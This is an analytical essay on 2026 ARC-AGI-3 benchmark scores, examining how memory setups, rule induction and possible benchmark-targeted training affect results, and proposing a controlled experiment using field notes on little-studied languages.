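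Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. The best model scored 0.51% when the benchmark came out in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that that model also finished five public games no model had completed before.

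By autumn, the result depended mainly on what information the model could retain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
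|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's official results include the right-hand scores for the three newer models but don't name the setup. Faisal attributes the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably used it too. These models' standard scores also come from Faisal.

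### Separating rule induction from memory and planning

Since each model has the same weights in both setups, the gaps of 16 to 48 points come from the surrounding software. For example, a player might work out on the first level that red tiles reverse the controls. If this isn't in the notes, the player has to discover it again on the next level, and the extra moves lower the score even though the player inferred the rule correctly both times. A low score in the standard setup is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at inferring rules.

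ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort support the same conclusion. In the standard setup, raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also lowered the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, the model scored over 98% at both levels. One explanation is that without that reasoning, the model had to work out the game again from its notes before each move, so extra reasoning helped more.

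Better memory cannot replace rule induction, though. With the two memory settings that OpenAI tested, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored over 98% on the semi-private games with the same kind of settings. The remaining difference must come from the models, whether from better rule induction, exploration or planning.

The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these improved most. GPT-6 Astra's symbolic descriptions of the games are some evidence for rule induction. The model also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be difficult without a fairly accurate idea of what each action does.

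The best systems that run without internet access also keep explicit records. Frieder's agents test a hypothesis about a game with a short batch of actions, then write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. The system does no training on the test games, and it scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, and nobody earned the $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for research papers with a system that gives the model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

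Entries could do well in the early stages without writing code. ARC Prize described one entry in a mid-2026 prize round, The Duck from Tufa Labs, that played by writing and running Python. But the second- and third-placed entries showed the board to a language model and asked it for the next action. The third could also generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but this feature was turned off in its best run.

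Two simpler tests would better separate rule induction from planning. To measure rule induction, researchers could give every model the same recording of a game and ask what happens after moves that are not in it. To measure planning, they could state the rules in full and ask the model to play. Zeng and colleagues' system already separates these steps, so researchers could test how accurately its program for a game predicts the results of new moves. That would measure rule induction much more directly than the 99% that the complete system scored on the public games.

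ARC-AGI-3 also keeps some of the advantages of the smaller tasks. Its cells have exact colours, with no blur or measurement error, and the player can test a guess within seconds, though each test uses up a move. A model still has to decide which cells form an object, but this is far easier than finding a tumour in a scan.

### How far the ability carries over

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is the strongest evidence that rule induction can transfer. The games provide no ready-made examples or stated task, yet models' scores rose from under 1% to 100% within about eight months on games whose contents are not public. The successful systems work much like those for smaller tasks, proposing a compact rule, testing it, recording the result and revising. Together with AlexNot-ODE's equations and Ellis and colleagues' grammars, these results strongly suggest that the approach works beyond lists and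 static grids.

Supporters can also point to mathematics. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities in two proofs from 2026, OpenAI's for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and Levent Alpöge's of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Neither problem is small, but a proof is exact, and a mathematician or computer can check it without an experiment. The proofs are good evidence that current models can handle very hard problems of this kind, but much weaker evidence about problems where the data are noisy or a test takes years.

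The best argument against transfer is that developers may have trained their models for this type of game. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that the reasoning of leading models was limited by their knowledge. If so, a sudden improvement on one benchmark could mean that the training data had begun to cover that benchmark.

Opus 5's results lend some support to this suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on a private set of games called Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when those games combined rules in unfamiliar ways. According to the article, targeted data and reinforcement learning are plausible reasons for the ARC-AGI-3 gain, though Anthropic has not explained it. This evidence covers only one model in July, and the newer models that scored near 100%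 in the autumn may do better on Witness.

Scores on the ARC benchmarks also show that skill at static puzzles does not automatically transfer to games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Poor memory between moves probably explains part of these gaps, but inferring a rule from prepared examples was clearly not enough to play the games well.

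Results from ordinary work are even less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI actually do, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The models may still infer rules well, since such work requires much besides rule induction, but their failure shows that near-perfect scores on puzzles and games are a poor predictor of performance where instructions are vague and success is hard to check.

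### Removing one advantage at a time

Existing studies usually change the task, the model and the scoring at the same time. The field still needs an experiment that starts from a single set of rules and removes the four advantages separately. Unpublished field notes on little-studied languages would suit this well, because the rules are real and the notes are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

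In the easiest version, every learner would receive clean transcriptions of regular words and could check any number of predicted forms at once. Four more versions would each add transcription errors, include irregular words, replace the transcriptions with recordings, or limit the learner to a few questions to a speaker. A final version would make all four changes. The learners should include a symbolic program search, a network meta-trained on invented languages, and a language model. The same language model should be tested both when it predicts word forms directly and when it writes rules that it can test. Researchers would count how many words each learner needs to reach a given accuracy on new words.

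If the learners that write rules lost their lead only when working from recordings, the obstacle would be perception, and a neural network that transcribes speech might remove it. If they lost it as soon as the data included irregular words, their lead would depend on the data following exact rules. It would then be unlikely to carry over to medicine or economics, however good the models became at proposing programs.
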